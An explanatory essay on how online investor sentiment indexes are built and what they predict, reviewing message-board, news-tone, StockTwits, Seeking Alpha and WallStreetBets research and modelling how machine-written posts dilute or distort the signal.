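# Machine-written posts and the information in online investor sentiment

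## What online sentiment measures, and what flooding it means

Online investor sentiment is the overall tone, optimistic or pessimistic, of what people write online about a stock or another asset. In 2000, private investors were already posting in huge numbers on the message boards of Yahoo! Finance and Raging Bull. Since then they have also used StockTwits (a network for short posts about stocks), Twitter (now X), Reddit forums such as WallStreetBets, and Seeking Alpha, which pays contributors for longer articles that editors review. Researchers summarize this writing as a sentiment index, one number for one asset over one period, usually a day, and data firms sell such numbers to professional investors. These indexes are mostly used for forecasting. An index has predictive content if knowing it today improves a forecast of later returns (roughly, percentage changes in price), volatility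 (how widely the price swings) or trading volume.

For most of that history, a person had to take the time to write each post. The writer might be ignorant or lying, but one person could type only so much. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write new text on request, removes that limit, and its output now appears on the same boards as human writing. A large and unknown share of the text may therefore come from machines. Whether online sentiment still carries information about markets depends on what sort of information the index carried to begin with and what sort of machine text is added.

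### From posts to a number

To build a sentiment index, researchers first collect posts about each company. Antweiler and Frank (2001), in *Is All That Talk Just Noise?*, gathered 1,559,621 messages posted during 2000 about 45 large American companies. Where a platform has no separate board for each company, researchers identify the company by its ticker, the short code under which its stock trades. StockTwits users put a dollar sign before the ticker, as in $AAPL for Apple. Cookson, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Signal*, kept only StockTwits posts that mention exactly one company, to be sure which one each opinion was about.

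The next step is to classify each text, and one tool for this is a word list. Tetlock's *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment* used a program to count how many words in sixteen years of a *Wall Street Journal* market column fell into each of 77 categories, such as negative words or words implying weakness. The method is easy to check but rather crude, since it counts the "bad" in "not bad" as negative.

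Antweiler and Frank used trained classifiers instead. They labelled 1,000 messages by hand as buy (25.2%), sell (5.5%) or hold (69.3%). The hold class contained some neutral opinions and a great deal of noise. A Naive Bayes program then calculated, for each word, how much more often it appeared in one class than in the rest. To label a new message, the program starts with the odds that any message is, say, a buy, and multiplies them by the ratio for each word in the message. A word three times as common in buy messages as in the rest triples the odds. The calculation doesn't take grammar into account. StockTwits users save researchers some of the labelling by tagging their own posts as bullish (expecting a rise) or bearish (expecting a fall). Researchers can now also use a language model, which needs written instructions rather than a thousand labelled examples.

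Last, the labels have to become one number. Antweiler and Frank tried several formulas and preferred this one, which they called bullishness:

B = ln[(1 + buy) / (1 + sell)]

Here *buy* and *sell* are the numbers of posts of each type in the period, and ln is the natural logarithm. B is positive when buy posts outnumber sell posts and zero when the counts are equal. Adding 1 to each count keeps the formula usable when one side has no posts, and the logarithm keeps very lopsided counts from producing extreme values of B. The formula leaves out hold posts because they are mostly noise.

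Suppose people have written 30 buy posts and 10 sell posts on a board. Then B = ln(31/11), or 1.04. If somebody adds 60 machine-written buy posts, B rises to ln(91/11), or 2.11. The index has roughly doubled, although nobody has changed their mind. The machine share, which is the fraction of posts in the index that are machine-written, is now 60%. This is an example of sentiment flooding, which means adding so much machine-written text to a discussion that it can change the index, whether or not anybody intended that result.

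How much the measure changes depends on the tone of the added posts and on how it is calculated. Cookson and colleagues score each post between −1 and +1 and average over all posts about a firm in a day, so neutral posts count, unlike in B. The table applies both methods to the same 60 extra posts.

| Posts on the board | Bullishness B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 buy, 10 sell | 1.04 | 0.50 |
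| the same, plus 60 buy | 2.11 | 0.80 |
| the same, plus 30 buy and 30 sell | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| the same, plus 60 neutral | 1.04 | 0.20 |

Adding sixty neutral machine-written summaries does not change B but cuts the average score by more than half. Quiet boards are also much easier to flood than busy ones. With 3 buy posts and 1 sell post, B is 0.69, and six more buy posts raise it to 1.61, nearly as large an increase as sixty buy posts caused on the larger board. In Cookson and colleagues' sample, the average stock drew 132 StockTwits posts a day, but daily counts ranged from 10 to 138,280.

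Researchers measure the number of posts separately from sentiment and call it attention, which a flood of posts raises whatever their tone. Cookson and colleagues found that attention largely moves together across platforms but sentiment hardly does. Between StockTwits and Twitter, the correlation was about 0.60 for attention and 0.13 for sentiment, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Online sentiment therefore depends on the platform, and a result from one may well not hold on another.

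### What it means to predict a return

The usual test is a regression, which fits a straight line to many past days:

return tomorrow = a + b × index today + error

The coefficient b is how much higher tomorrow's return is, on average, when today's index is one unit higher. R² is the share of the variation in returns that the fitted line accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Researchers normally include other variables, such as news coverage and past returns, so that b reflects only what the index adds to them.

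Cookson and colleagues ran such a regression on about 819,000 firm-days between 2012 and 2021, with the next day's abnormal return (the stock's return minus the market's) as the outcome. When StockTwits sentiment was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from its average), the next day's abnormal return was 0.058 percentage points higher. The standard deviation of those returns was 7.124 percentage points. Squaring the ratio of these two numbers suggests that sentiment by itself explains roughly 0.007% of the variation in returns. The estimate is very small, but it is nearly five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

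Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, argue that an R² like that should be compared with the square of the Sharpe ratio, not with 100%. The Sharpe ratio is an asset's average return above the riskless interest rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. They consider an investor who trades off average return against variance. Without any signal, this investor earns an average excess return of S²/γ, where S is the Sharpe ratio and γ measures dislike of risk. An investor who sees the signal buys more on promising days and less on poor ones, and earns (S² + R²) / [γ(1 − R²)]. When R² and S² are both small, the proportional gain is about R²/S².

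For American stocks since 1871, the monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.108, and its square is about 1.2%. A predictor with a monthly R² of only 0.43% therefore raises the average excess return by 0.43/1.2, or about 36%. The squared Sharpe ratio is smaller over shorter periods, roughly 0.06% for a single trading day, so a daily R² of a few hundredths of a percent for the whole market would be valuable in theory.

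The gain exists only on paper, because part of it is payment for taking more risk and the calculation leaves out trading costs. An edge of 0.058 percentage points is less than six cents on a hundred dollars, and a trader who pursued it every day would repeatedly pay the gap between buying and selling prices. Campbell and Thompson say that regressions with a large R² would be "too profitable to believe", so a sentiment index that seems to explain a fifth of the variation in the next day's returns most likely contains a mistake.

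They also insist on testing out of sample, which means estimating the line on earlier data and comparing its forecasts on later data with a plain historical average. Flooding adds a reason to do this, because a coefficient estimated from years of human posts may not hold on a board full of machine-written ones.

### Why sentiment might predict prices at all

Posters may know something the rest of the market does not yet know. A customer may have noticed empty shelves, or an amateur may have read the company's accounts carefully. If so, the price later moves toward their view and stays there. Tetlock uses whether the price move lasts to tell information apart from mood.

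Posters' own trades may push the price. If many retail investors (individuals who trade for their own accounts) feel optimistic and buy, sellers want a higher price, and the stock rises although nothing about the company has changed. Later it drifts back. Tetlock treats this reversal as the mark of sentiment in the strict sense. In this case, the index predicts both the rise and the later fall but contains no news about the company.

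Posts may also merely echo recent price moves. Antweiler and Frank saw signs that small traders bought a stock first and praised it online straight afterwards. Past returns weakly predict future returns, so an index that copies them would too. Cookson, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Market Signals from Social Media*, built a market-wide index for 2013 to 2021 and found that high sentiment tends to follow several days of rising prices. When sentiment is one standard deviation higher, the return on the S&P 500 (an index of large American companies) is on average 0.37 percentage points lower over the next 20 days. Their regression controls for returns over the preceding weeks, so the index probably captures more than past prices. But buying pressure would also produce a run-up followed by a reversal, and data of this kind do not cleanly separate the two explanations.

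The damage a flood does depends on whether posters know something about the company. When they do, machine posts dilute their information, because a model with no inside view of the company adds variation unrelated to it. Machine posts that are equally cheerful every day do less harm than posts whose tone varies, because they mostly shift the index by a constant and leave its ups and downs in place. Machine text can also add information, for example by summarising an obscure filing that few people would have read. Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, treat the balance between "information enhancement" and "information distortion" as an open question that depends on the platform.

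If a sentiment index predicted returns because the people posting also traded, each post with no trader behind it weakens the link between posts and trading. But if people read the machine-written posts and buy, the posts themselves move the price. The index might then predict returns, including their reversal, even better than before, while containing no information about the company.

If online sentiment only echoes past prices, flooding it with machine-written posts does little damage. Software that praises whichever stock rose yesterday echoes prices as well as people do. Such sentiment also adds little information, since anyone can look up yesterday's price for free.

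Using the number of posts to predict volatility and trading volume raises a similar issue. In *Is All That Talk Just Noise?* (2004), Antweiler and Frank reported that messages helped to predict volatility but had only an economically small effect on returns. They suggested that posting might precede trading because people think before they trade and post while they are thinking. Machine-written posts don't come from people considering a trade, so a count that includes them no longer measures how much of that thinking is going on.

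### Four kinds of automated text

The terms "AI posts", "bots" and "manipulation" cover four different activities that affect a sentiment index in different ways, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

A machine-written post may express a person's sincere opinion. For example, an investor with shaky English might ask a language model to draft a post, which would still represent one person's view. Hirshleifer and colleagues used a commercial detector to estimate which Seeking Alpha articles were AI-generated. They found that authors used AI 22% more often for companies they had not written about in the previous half-year, which looks more like help with unfamiliar research than like spam. Deleting all machine-written text from a sentiment index would therefore also remove human judgement.

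Filler is text people post for attention or money, with little opinion behind it. Its writers are not trying to trick anyone about the stock and may not own it. Seeking Alpha pays its writers a fixed sum per article plus an amount that depends on views by paying subscribers, and once writing takes almost no effort, payment per piece rewards volume. *The AI Content Problem*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, discusses research on what happened when AI-generated articles flooded Seeking Alpha and then abruptly disappeared. In a case like that, filler is hard to tell from assisted writing because they differ in the author's intentions and effort, which may not show in the wording.

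Bots are accounts run by software. Some may use a language model, but many only repost or paste the same line under every popular stock. They distort any index that weights every post equally, because it counts fifty copies of a post as fifty opinions. Antweiler and Frank tried giving less weight to frequent posters, and their results from 2000 barely changed. Cookson and colleagues dropped every account that had posted more than 1,000 times in a single day, to exclude bots. That rule removes the most obvious bots, but an account that posted 500 times a day about one stock would pass, and on an average day it would post more about that stock than everyone else combined.

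A campaign is a set of accounts that post together to push one message, and some campaigns are meant to mislead. In the classic scheme, the pump and dump, someone buys an asset, talks its price up with false or exaggerated claims, then sells to people who believed them. The scheme is much older than language models. Antweiler and Frank quote Michael Lewis's account, in *The New York Times*, of a 15-year-old who would buy a stock, write a single message about it, and post it on perhaps 200 Yahoo boards between five and eight in the morning, before school. He rotated four screen names and made new ones when Yahoo cut him off. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, accused him of trying to seem like more than one person, but Lewis thought the boy was trying to simulate an appearance on television.

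With a language model, the same boy could have given each screen name its own voice and its own reasons for liking the stock. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has warned that generative AI could increase fraud and disinformation in financial markets. But people can also write all of a campaign's posts themselves, and a tool that looks only for machine-written text would miss that campaign.

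## What message boards and news tone predicted before language models

Judging whether machine-written posts have made online sentiment less informative requires knowing how informative it was when people wrote nearly all of it. Researchers have tried to measure this since the late 1990s, with widely varying results. Posts on ordinary message boards were mostly poor predictors of the next day's price, but somewhat better predictors of trading volume. The evidence on returns is stronger for posts containing analysis of a company, but even that effect disappeared on the best-known forum in early 2021, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought language models to the general public.

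### Message boards and the next day's price

The early studies were small. Das, Martínez-Jerez and Tufano (2005), in *e-Information*, collected 170,000 messages written between July 1998 and January 1999 about Amazon, Delta Air Lines, General Magic and Geoworks. They scored the messages' tone with language software and compared the scores with news and share prices. According to LeCompte, in *Can You Learn Anything from Stock Message Boards?*, tone followed the share price and did not predict it. Posters did pass on news before the wider media covered it, and occasionally before the company announced it. So the boards carried some information, but it didn't show up in the balance of buy and sell opinions, though four stocks are too few for firm conclusions.

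Tumarkin and Whitelaw (2001), in *News or Noise?*, avoided having to classify messages by using RagingBull, where posters could attach a rating to each message, from strong buy to strong sell. An earlier version of the study, Tumarkin's *Internet Message Board Activity and Market Efficiency*, covers 181,633 messages about 73 internet companies from April 1999 to February 2000. About a quarter of the messages had a short-term rating. On a scale from −2 for strong sell to +2 for strong buy, the average company scored 1.56, so posters were nearly always enthusiastic.

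The study identified days when a board was unusually busy, with a message count more than two standard deviations above its five-day average, and compared the stock's return around those days with its industry's return. On the busy days, changes in opinion and abnormal returns moved together. Prices tended to rise slightly before days of strongly positive opinion, but there was little or no evidence that opinion predicted anything afterwards. The study described these results as consistent with market efficiency, the idea that prices already reflect public information.

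Tumarkin cites a 1999 study by Peter Wysocki that did find a link between message volume and returns. Across 3,000 stocks on Yahoo, a doubling of overnight messages relative to the average was associated with an abnormal return of 0.18% the next day. Wysocki counted messages and ignored what they recommended, so his result is about attention.

The results from Antweiler and Frank's larger sample from 2000 fall in between. Their 2002 draft reported no useful prediction of returns, but the version they published in 2004 reported a small effect. According to a *New York Times* column by the economist Hal Varian, quoted in Investment Executive's *Good stock advice or online noise?*, the number of messages on one day weakly predicted the next day's return, and the effect reversed on the following trading day. Such a quick reversal looks like the result of buying or selling pressure.

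The tone of those messages also changed surprisingly little in response to events. An index of the internet companies in the sample fell by more than 40% during 2000, while the older companies' index fell by about 5%. Posters still remained more bullish about the internet companies all year. Antweiler and Frank had expected some optimism, because people who own a stock are more likely to write about it and small investors can't easily bet against a stock.

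A decade later, Kim and Kim (2014), in *Investor sentiment from internet message postings and the predictability of stock returns*, studied a much larger sample of more than 32 million Yahoo messages about 91 companies from 2005 to 2010. According to CXO Advisory's *Message Board Insights?*, about 26% of the messages carried an explicit rating, and the researchers trained an algorithm on those to label the rest. If one person posted several times about a stock within the same period, they counted only the latest message, which keeps a few frequent posters from dominating. They found no evidence that sentiment predicted returns over the next day, week or month, or that it predicted earnings surprises, the gap between the profit a company reports and the profit analysts expected. Sentiment was, however, positively related to past returns. Posting increased before extreme price changes, but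 its tone did not predict their direction.

Message-board sentiment about large, widely followed companies seems mostly to follow price changes, so it has little forecasting ability for large numbers of machine-written posts to destroy.

Small companies may be different. *Online talk* (Sabherwal, Sarkar and Zhang, 2008) found that talk about the very small stocks that online posters favour did predict the next day's abnormal return. Posters may know things about obscure companies that nobody else has noticed, or a few readers who buy a thinly traded stock on the same morning may push up its price. A one-day result isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Small companies' message boards are also quiet, which makes them easy to flood. On Yahoo between 1999 and 2001, the most discussed company drew almost 25,000 messages a month, while the median company drew only 23.

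Even on busier boards, any predictive content may come from a handful of people. According to the University of Iowa's *Study suggests Yahoo! message board users can predict market movements*, researchers there found that users had a small ability to predict prices and that this ability lasted one day. Three percent of the commenters wrote half of the posts, and the predictive ability nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the heaviest posters. If that holds elsewhere, machine-written posts could hide the signal once they outnumber the posts of a few people, long before they outnumber all human posts.

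### What the number of messages predicted

The number of messages was a better predictor than their content, at least for trading volume and volatility. Antweiler and Frank used a Granger test, which checks whether one series helps to forecast another. They found that a forecast of a stock's trading volume based on its volume over the previous two days improved when they added the number of messages on those days. When the number of messages was one standard deviation higher than usual, trading volume was 0.16 standard deviations higher the next day and about 0.11 higher the day after. The effect came mainly from small trades, which fits the idea that posters were mostly day traders. It remained after Antweiler and Frank controlled for *Wall Street Journal* articles about the companies. Over 15-minute intervals, however, trading was better at predicting posting than the reverse.

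In Antweiler and Frank's data, the number of messages helped forecast volatility, but the tone of the messages did little. Kim and Kim tested tone and found that it predicted neither trading volume nor volatility once they had controlled for past returns and for the persistence of both series. Their result therefore does not contradict Antweiler and Frank's finding about message counts.

Disagreement among posters also seems to matter. Antweiler and Frank found that trading volume was higher when posters disagreed more, which makes sense because every trade needs a buyer and a seller. Cookson and Niessner (2016), in *Why Don't We Agree?*, studied StockTwits, where users can state their investment approach. They found that changes in disagreement forecast abnormal trading volume, and that differences between users with different approaches accounted for 54% of the disagreement about a company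 on a given day. An index of average opinion alone leaves out this information.

Heavy discussion may also be a bad sign for a stock over longer periods. Antweiler and Frank (2002), in *Internet Stock Message Boards and Stock Returns*, counted more than 35 million Yahoo messages from 1999 to 2001. Each month they sorted companies into five equal groups by the number of messages in the previous month. They then calculated what a dollar invested in each group would have become, updating the stocks every month. The returns in the table run from February 1999 to December 2001.

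| Group of companies | Average messages per company per month | $1 became (same amount in each stock) | $1 became (more in larger companies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most discussed | 925 | $1.17 | $0.87 |
| Second | 79 | $1.63 | $1.03 |
| Third | 24 | $1.68 | $1.04 |
| Fourth | 7 | $1.58 | $1.26 |
| Least discussed | 1 | $1.55 | $1.27 |

The most discussed companies did worst in both columns, and their prices swung the most. Of 10,000 random portfolios with the same amount in each stock, hardly any did as badly as the most discussed group. With more money in larger companies, a good many did worse, so chance could explain the $0.87.

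Pump-and-dump schemes would produce this sort of pattern, but mainly among small companies, which are easier to manipulate. Returns were at least as poor among medium-sized and large companies, so Antweiler and Frank doubted that manipulation was the main cause and thought disagreement among investors was a better explanation. When pessimists can't easily bet against a stock, optimists set its price, and the price falls later as the disagreement fades.

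I would not lean on this result too heavily.

The most discussed of the five groups of companies was at or near the top until mid-2000, then collapsed along with internet stocks. After adjustment for standard measures of risk, such as company size and exposure to the overall market, it had the highest unexplained returns of the five. The pattern may therefore reflect which stocks people liked to discuss during the internet bubble more than any general effect of posting.

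### News tone and the reversal

Newspapers offer a longer record than message boards and a clearer example of reversal. Tetlock studied the *Wall Street Journal*'s "Abreast of the Market" column from 1984 to 1999. He used principal components analysis to find the weighted combination of his 77 word categories that varied most from day to day, so he did not have to decide in advance which categories mattered. The result mostly measured gloom, with heavy weights on words about negative outlooks, weakness, failure and falling. He set the weights from one year's columns and applied them to the next year's, so that the measure used only what a trader could have known at the time.

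Tetlock then tested whether the column's pessimism predicted the market's return, controlling for returns, trading volume and volatility over the previous five trading days. When pessimism was one standard deviation higher, the Dow Jones index returned roughly 0.08 percentage points less the next day, and most of that difference reversed within a week. Unusually high or low pessimism also predicted heavy trading. Falling prices, in turn, made the next column more pessimistic.

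The column contained hardly any news, because its writers wrote it around the close of trading to explain what the market had just done. Tetlock thought it unlikely to contain anything that traders on the exchange floor didn't already know. By his test of whether a price move lasts, the rebound suggests either that gloomy investors sold or that investors had become less willing to take risks, two explanations that would look the same in the data.

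### Posts that contain analysis

Longer articles on Seeking Alpha were better predictors than message boards. *Wisdom of Crowds* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2014) covers articles by about 6,500 authors and comments by about 180,000 users on more than 7,000 companies from 2005 to 2012. It measures tone by the share of negative words. A higher share in articles and comments predicted lower returns over the next three months, and tone also predicted earnings surprises.

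The earnings result is more persuasive because a popular article can push down a share price by frightening its readers, but it can't reduce profits the company has already made. If negative articles tend to come before disappointing profits, the most likely reason is that some of the writers understood the company better than the analysts did.

Chen, Peng and Zhou (2024), in *Wisdom or Whims?*, looked for the same difference within StockTwits. Their sample has 96 million messages by about 840,000 users on some 7,800 stocks from January 2010 to June 2023, so only its last few months come after ChatGPT's release. They used language models to sort the messages by type of reasoning, such as fundamental analysis, which looks at a company's business, for example its earnings, and technical analysis, which tries to forecast a price from its past movements.

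Most messages (69%) mentioned no strategy, and many of those were memes or catchphrases such as "to the moon". Among the rest, 44% used fundamental analysis and 29% technical analysis. Bullish fundamental messages predicted higher returns and bullish technical messages predicted lower ones, with effects lasting up to a week. Bullish messages that relied on other ideas, such as mergers, also came before lower returns. Messages without a strategy had no significant relationship with later returns.

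Only about one message in seven belonged to the group whose optimism came before price rises, while more than one in six belonged to the groups whose optimism came before falls. An index that averages all the messages mixes these opposite signals with a lot of noise. This may be one reason Cookson and colleagues found such a small effect when they averaged posts on the same platform.

Technical messages were more informative when a larger share of the people posting described themselves as professionals, while fundamental messages were about equally informative either way. Messages about the long term were more informative than messages about the next few days. Technical optimism also had the strongest link to herding on Robinhood, a commission-free trading app, where a stock would suddenly gain many new holders. This is consistent with people who see the same chart buying together and overpaying.

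### WallStreetBets before and after GameStop

A signal on the Reddit forum WallStreetBets seems to have vanished within a few months. The forum's members became famous in January 2021 for buying shares in GameStop, a struggling video game retailer. Many professional investors had sold GameStop short, meaning they had borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. When a price rises instead, short sellers may have to buy shares to limit their losses, which pushes the price up further in what is called a short squeeze.

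Bradley, Hanousek and colleagues studied "due diligence" reports on Wallstreetbets in *Place Your Bets?* (2024). Posters label these reports as research, and moderators check that they contain some analysis and a clear recommendation. The published sample has 5,050 reports from July 2018 to June 2021, according to Such Science's *New study finds Wallstreetbets tips have declined in predictive value since 2021*.

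The same authors' first results, in *The market consequences of investment advice on Reddit's Wallstreetbets* (2021), included no data from after the squeeze. A stock gained 1.1% on average in the two days around a buy report, then drifted up by another 2% over the next month and nearly 5% over the next quarter. If readers' buying had merely pushed up the price, it should have fallen back.

In a later draft, summarised on the website of the investment firm Alpha Architect, each additional buy report before the squeeze was associated with a return 5.17 percentage points higher over the following month. Without GameStop and AMC, a cinema chain whose shares also soared in 2021, the figure was 2.33 points. More than half of the estimate therefore depended on those two stocks, but the remainder was still very large compared with the effects found for message boards.

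The reports also predicted earnings surprises. According to Such Science, a company was 5.4 percentage points more likely to beat analysts' profit forecasts if someone had posted a buy report on it in the five days before the earnings announcement. As with Seeking Alpha, this suggests that the writers had real knowledge about the companies.

After the squeeze, between January and June 2021, the reports no longer predicted returns or had any relationship with news about future profits. Buy reports were associated with worse revisions to analysts' forecasts.

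The forum grew from 500,000 users in July 2018 to 10.7 million in June 2021, and many of the newcomers may have wanted to repeat the GameStop trade. The share of reports that argued for pushing up a price through coordinated buying rose by 165%, and the share about attention-grabbing stocks rose by 75%. The loss of information came mainly from these two kinds of report. After the squeeze, 95% of reports recommended buying.

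Six months is a short period, and it was a very unusual one for the speculative stocks that the forum liked, so the vanished returns might partly reflect a bad half-year for such stocks. The earnings results are harder to explain that way, since a falling share price does not make a company miss its profit forecast. The authors think that investors who can tell good reports from bad ones might still learn something from the forum.

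Chen, Peng and Zhou found that every type of message on StockTwits became less informative after the GameStop squeeze, with the largest drop in technical messages. Writers on Seeking Alpha, however, did not shift towards speculative stocks the way WallStreetBets users did. The site's editors and less anonymous authors may be part of the reason, but the evidence does not isolate the effect of either.

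The forum as a whole was not a good source of advice before 2021 either. Ryan Chacon, Thibaut Morillon and Ruixiang Wang collected 221,255 recommendations from 2012 to the first quarter of 2021. They simulated a portfolio that bought the stocks people recommended buying and bet against the ones people recommended selling, with holding periods from one day to one year. None of these earned a return distinguishable from zero after adjusting for risk, and the results before 2021 were much the same. Frequent posters did no better, with a median two-day return of −0.38% among the 40 most active. The information that Bradley and colleagues found was in a small set of research posts, which a forum-wide sentiment index would have obscured.

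The GameStop squeeze came 22 months before the release of ChatGPT. A study that compares WallStreetBets posts from 2019 and 2024 is likely to find less information in the later posts, but language models cannot have caused the part of the decline that happened in early 2021. A better study would begin after June 2021, or would compare boards that received a lot of machine-written text with similar boards that received little. Millions of newcomers typing their own posts were apparently enough to drown out the research on the forum.

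### From a past pattern to a forecast

These studies all look for a pattern between text and later prices in historical data, but such a pattern does not prove that the text moved the price. Suppose workers at a supplier go on strike one evening. Some investors post about it that night, and others sell the next morning. The posts come first and help forecast the fall, so they would pass a Granger test, although the price would have fallen without them. Antweiler and Frank warn that a variable missing from the regression can make posts appear to move prices, and their control for *Wall Street Journal* articles covers only one source of news. To isolate the effect of posts, researchers need an event that changes the posts and nothing else. Some studies of machine-written articles have tried to find one.

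A forecaster may not care what causes a pattern, as long as it continues. But the published estimates probably make the pattern look more dependable than it is. Antweiler and Frank, for example, tried three formulas for bullishness and reported results for the one that performed best. That is a reasonable way to test whether a board contains any information, but a formula chosen this way will usually do a little worse on new data.

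A pattern may also fade because people learn about it. If traders know that good research posts come before a month of rising prices, they will buy within minutes of a post, and the later gain will shrink. Trading costs reduce the gain further, especially for small companies, where the message-board results look best. Antweiler and Frank assumed a cost of five cents per share in their monthly portfolios. This reduced returns by 0.5% a year for the largest companies in the most discussed group and by 11.5% a year for small companies in the middle group.

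VanEck's BUZZ fund offers a rough test with real money. It holds the 75 large American stocks that people discuss most favourably on social media and elsewhere online. Alpha Architect found that BUZZ returned −3.58% a year between April 2021 and March 2024, while a Vanguard fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 11.58%. BUZZ started trading only weeks after the GameStop squeeze, so its record doesn't establish whether traders had used up the signal, newcomers had already diluted it, or the kind of stock people enjoy talking about had a poor few years.

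## Theory and simulation: what machine-written posts do to a sentiment signal

Most message boards gave weak forecasts of returns even when people wrote nearly all the posts. How far machine-written text would worsen those forecasts depends on its volume, how its tone varies, and how readers and writers respond to it.

### Mixing human and machine posts

Suppose an index is the average score of all posts about a stock on one day. Let s be the average tone of the human posts, b the average tone of the machine-written posts, and φ (phi) the machine share. The index is then

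m = (1 − φ)s + φb

For simplicity, let s have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose also that s alone would predict the next day's return with an R² of 1%, which is higher than the estimates for StockTwits.

Some machine text may be equally cheerful every day. Say its tone is always 1 and it makes up 30% of the posts. If s is the average tone of the human posts, the index changes from s to 0.7s + 0.3, so it is higher and varies less. A researcher who fits a new line to the new data loses no information, because subtracting 0.3 and dividing by 0.7 gives back s. A trader who keeps using the line fitted to the old data gets forecasts that are too optimistic on average and respond too weakly to changes in human opinion.

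This holds only if the machine share stays the same. Suppose the tone of the machine posts is always 2, but they make up 20% of posts on half of the days and 60% on the other half. The index then moves with the machine share, and R² falls from 1% to about 0.64%. A researcher who knew each day's share could correct for this, so AI detectors could be useful for estimating it, despite their errors.

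Machine text may also vary in tone for reasons that have nothing to do with the company, such as the wording of a prompt. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of its average tone, and suppose b is independent of s. The machine part of the index is then pure noise, and it shrinks R² by the factor

(1 − φ)² / [(1 − φ)² + φ²σ_b²]

The numerator is the variance that human opinion contributes to the index, and the denominator is the index's total variance. The table shows how much of the original 1% R² remains.

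| Machine share φ | σ_b = 0.3 | σ_b = 1 | σ_b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00% | 0.99% | 0.90% |
| 30% | 0.98% | 0.84% | 0.38% |
| 50% | 0.92% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| 70% | 0.67% | 0.16% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 0.12% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

The damage that machine-written posts do to a sentiment signal depends on how much their tone varies as well as on their share of all posts. A machine share of 30% does little damage if the tone of the machine posts varies as much as the tone of the human ones, but it removes more than 60% of the signal's predictive content if their tone varies three times as much.

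A weaker signal also takes longer to detect. An estimate divided by its standard error is roughly the square root of the product of R² and the number of days, and researchers usually want that ratio to be at least 2. This takes about 400 trading days with an R² of 1%, but about 2,500, or ten years, with an R² of 0.16%. Few online forums keep the same users and rules for that long, so a signal could remain after machine-written posts arrive and still be too weak for anyone to confirm.

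Machine posts that copy human opinion are less harmful. If b equals s, then m equals s whatever the machine share is. But the copies add no information, so an analyst who counts them as new opinions will be too confident. They do more damage if they copy some people more than others. Suppose 100 people post their independent opinions, and software then rewrites one of those posts 100 times. One person's view now makes up about half of the board's 200 posts, and the average is only as reliable as the average of about four independent opinions.

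A manipulator's posts differ because their tone is linked to what the price will do next. In a pump and dump, for example, the praise might lift the price today and the manipulator's selling lower it tomorrow. Suppose tomorrow's return is 0.1s − 0.2b plus random noise, and σ_b is 1. Human optimism then comes before a small rise, and machine optimism before a larger fall. The covariance between the index and the return, which is positive when the two tend to move together, is

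0.1(1 − φ) − 0.2φ = 0.1 − 0.3φ

With a machine share of 30%, the covariance between the index and later returns is +0.01, so a high index still comes before slightly higher returns. At one third, the covariance is zero and the index does not predict returns. At 40%, the covariance is −0.02, and a trader who relies on the old pattern buys just as the manipulator is selling.

If the variance of the return is 1, human posts alone give an R² of 1% here as well. With a machine share of 70%, R² is about 2.1%, so the index predicts returns about twice as well, but in the opposite direction and with hardly any information about the company. The example keeps the effect of b on the price fixed. More machine posts would probably move the price more, so the sign would change at some other machine share. A study that pools stocks with and without such campaigns might find no relationship between sentiment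 and returns, because the positive and negative relationships cancel.

Machine text also affects the number of posts, which was the better predictor of trading volume. If software always adds two posts for every human one, the total is three times the human count and rises and falls with it. If software instead adds about 500 posts a day however much people post, a doubling of human posts from 10 to 20 raises the total only from 510 to 520. Small daily changes in the software's output would hide that increase.

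### Why more posts don't always average out

One might hope that the quirks of individual machine posts cancel out when there are enough of them. That is true only if the quirks are unrelated. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the formula for N errors that each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ (rho) with one another:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

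The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same. With σ² = 1 and uncorrelated errors, the variance is 0.01 for 100 posts and 0.0001 for 10,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 0.208 for 100 posts and still 0.200 for 10,000.

Thousands of machine posts with unrelated quirks have almost the same average tone every day, so σ_b is close to zero. If one person generated them all from the same prompt, or if they all respond to the same headline, they share a tone that averaging more posts won't remove. People also share moods, as they did on WallStreetBets in 2021, so human and machine posts differ in this respect only by degree.

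Using different language models may not solve the problem. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 invented market situations and recorded how much each would buy or sell. They then removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and found that what remained was clearly correlated across models. Averaging over more models would not have reduced the variance of this remainder below about 0.010, roughly half the 0.021 of a single model.

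More capable models agreed more with one another, while having the same developer made no detectable difference. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so they provide weaker evidence on capability than 21 independent data points would. The experiment measured trades, and the tone of posts may behave differently.

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language models traded alongside software that bought and sold at random. In each round, every language model received eight pieces of market commentary. When the comments pointed in different directions, prices followed the true value more closely than they did with random traders alone.

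In another version, all eight comments claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. The average pricing error then grew with the share of language-model traders, reaching five to seven times the baseline when they made up the whole market. The comments also told the traders to use the lower value, so this was a harsher test than ordinary gossip would be. But the formula does predict the contrast between mixed and unanimous commentary.

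### Readers who adjust

Investors who know that some of the posts are machine-written can allow for it. If the tone of the machine posts is constant, they subtract it. If it varies independently of human opinion, the best estimate of s is the index multiplied by

(1 − φ) / [(1 − φ)² + φ²σ_b²]

With σ_b = 1 and a machine share of 30%, the multiplier is 1.21, which scales the index up to offset the dilution of human opinion by machine posts. With a share of 70%, it is 0.52, because most of the movement in the index is noise. This adjustment stops readers from overreacting, but it doesn't recover the lost R².

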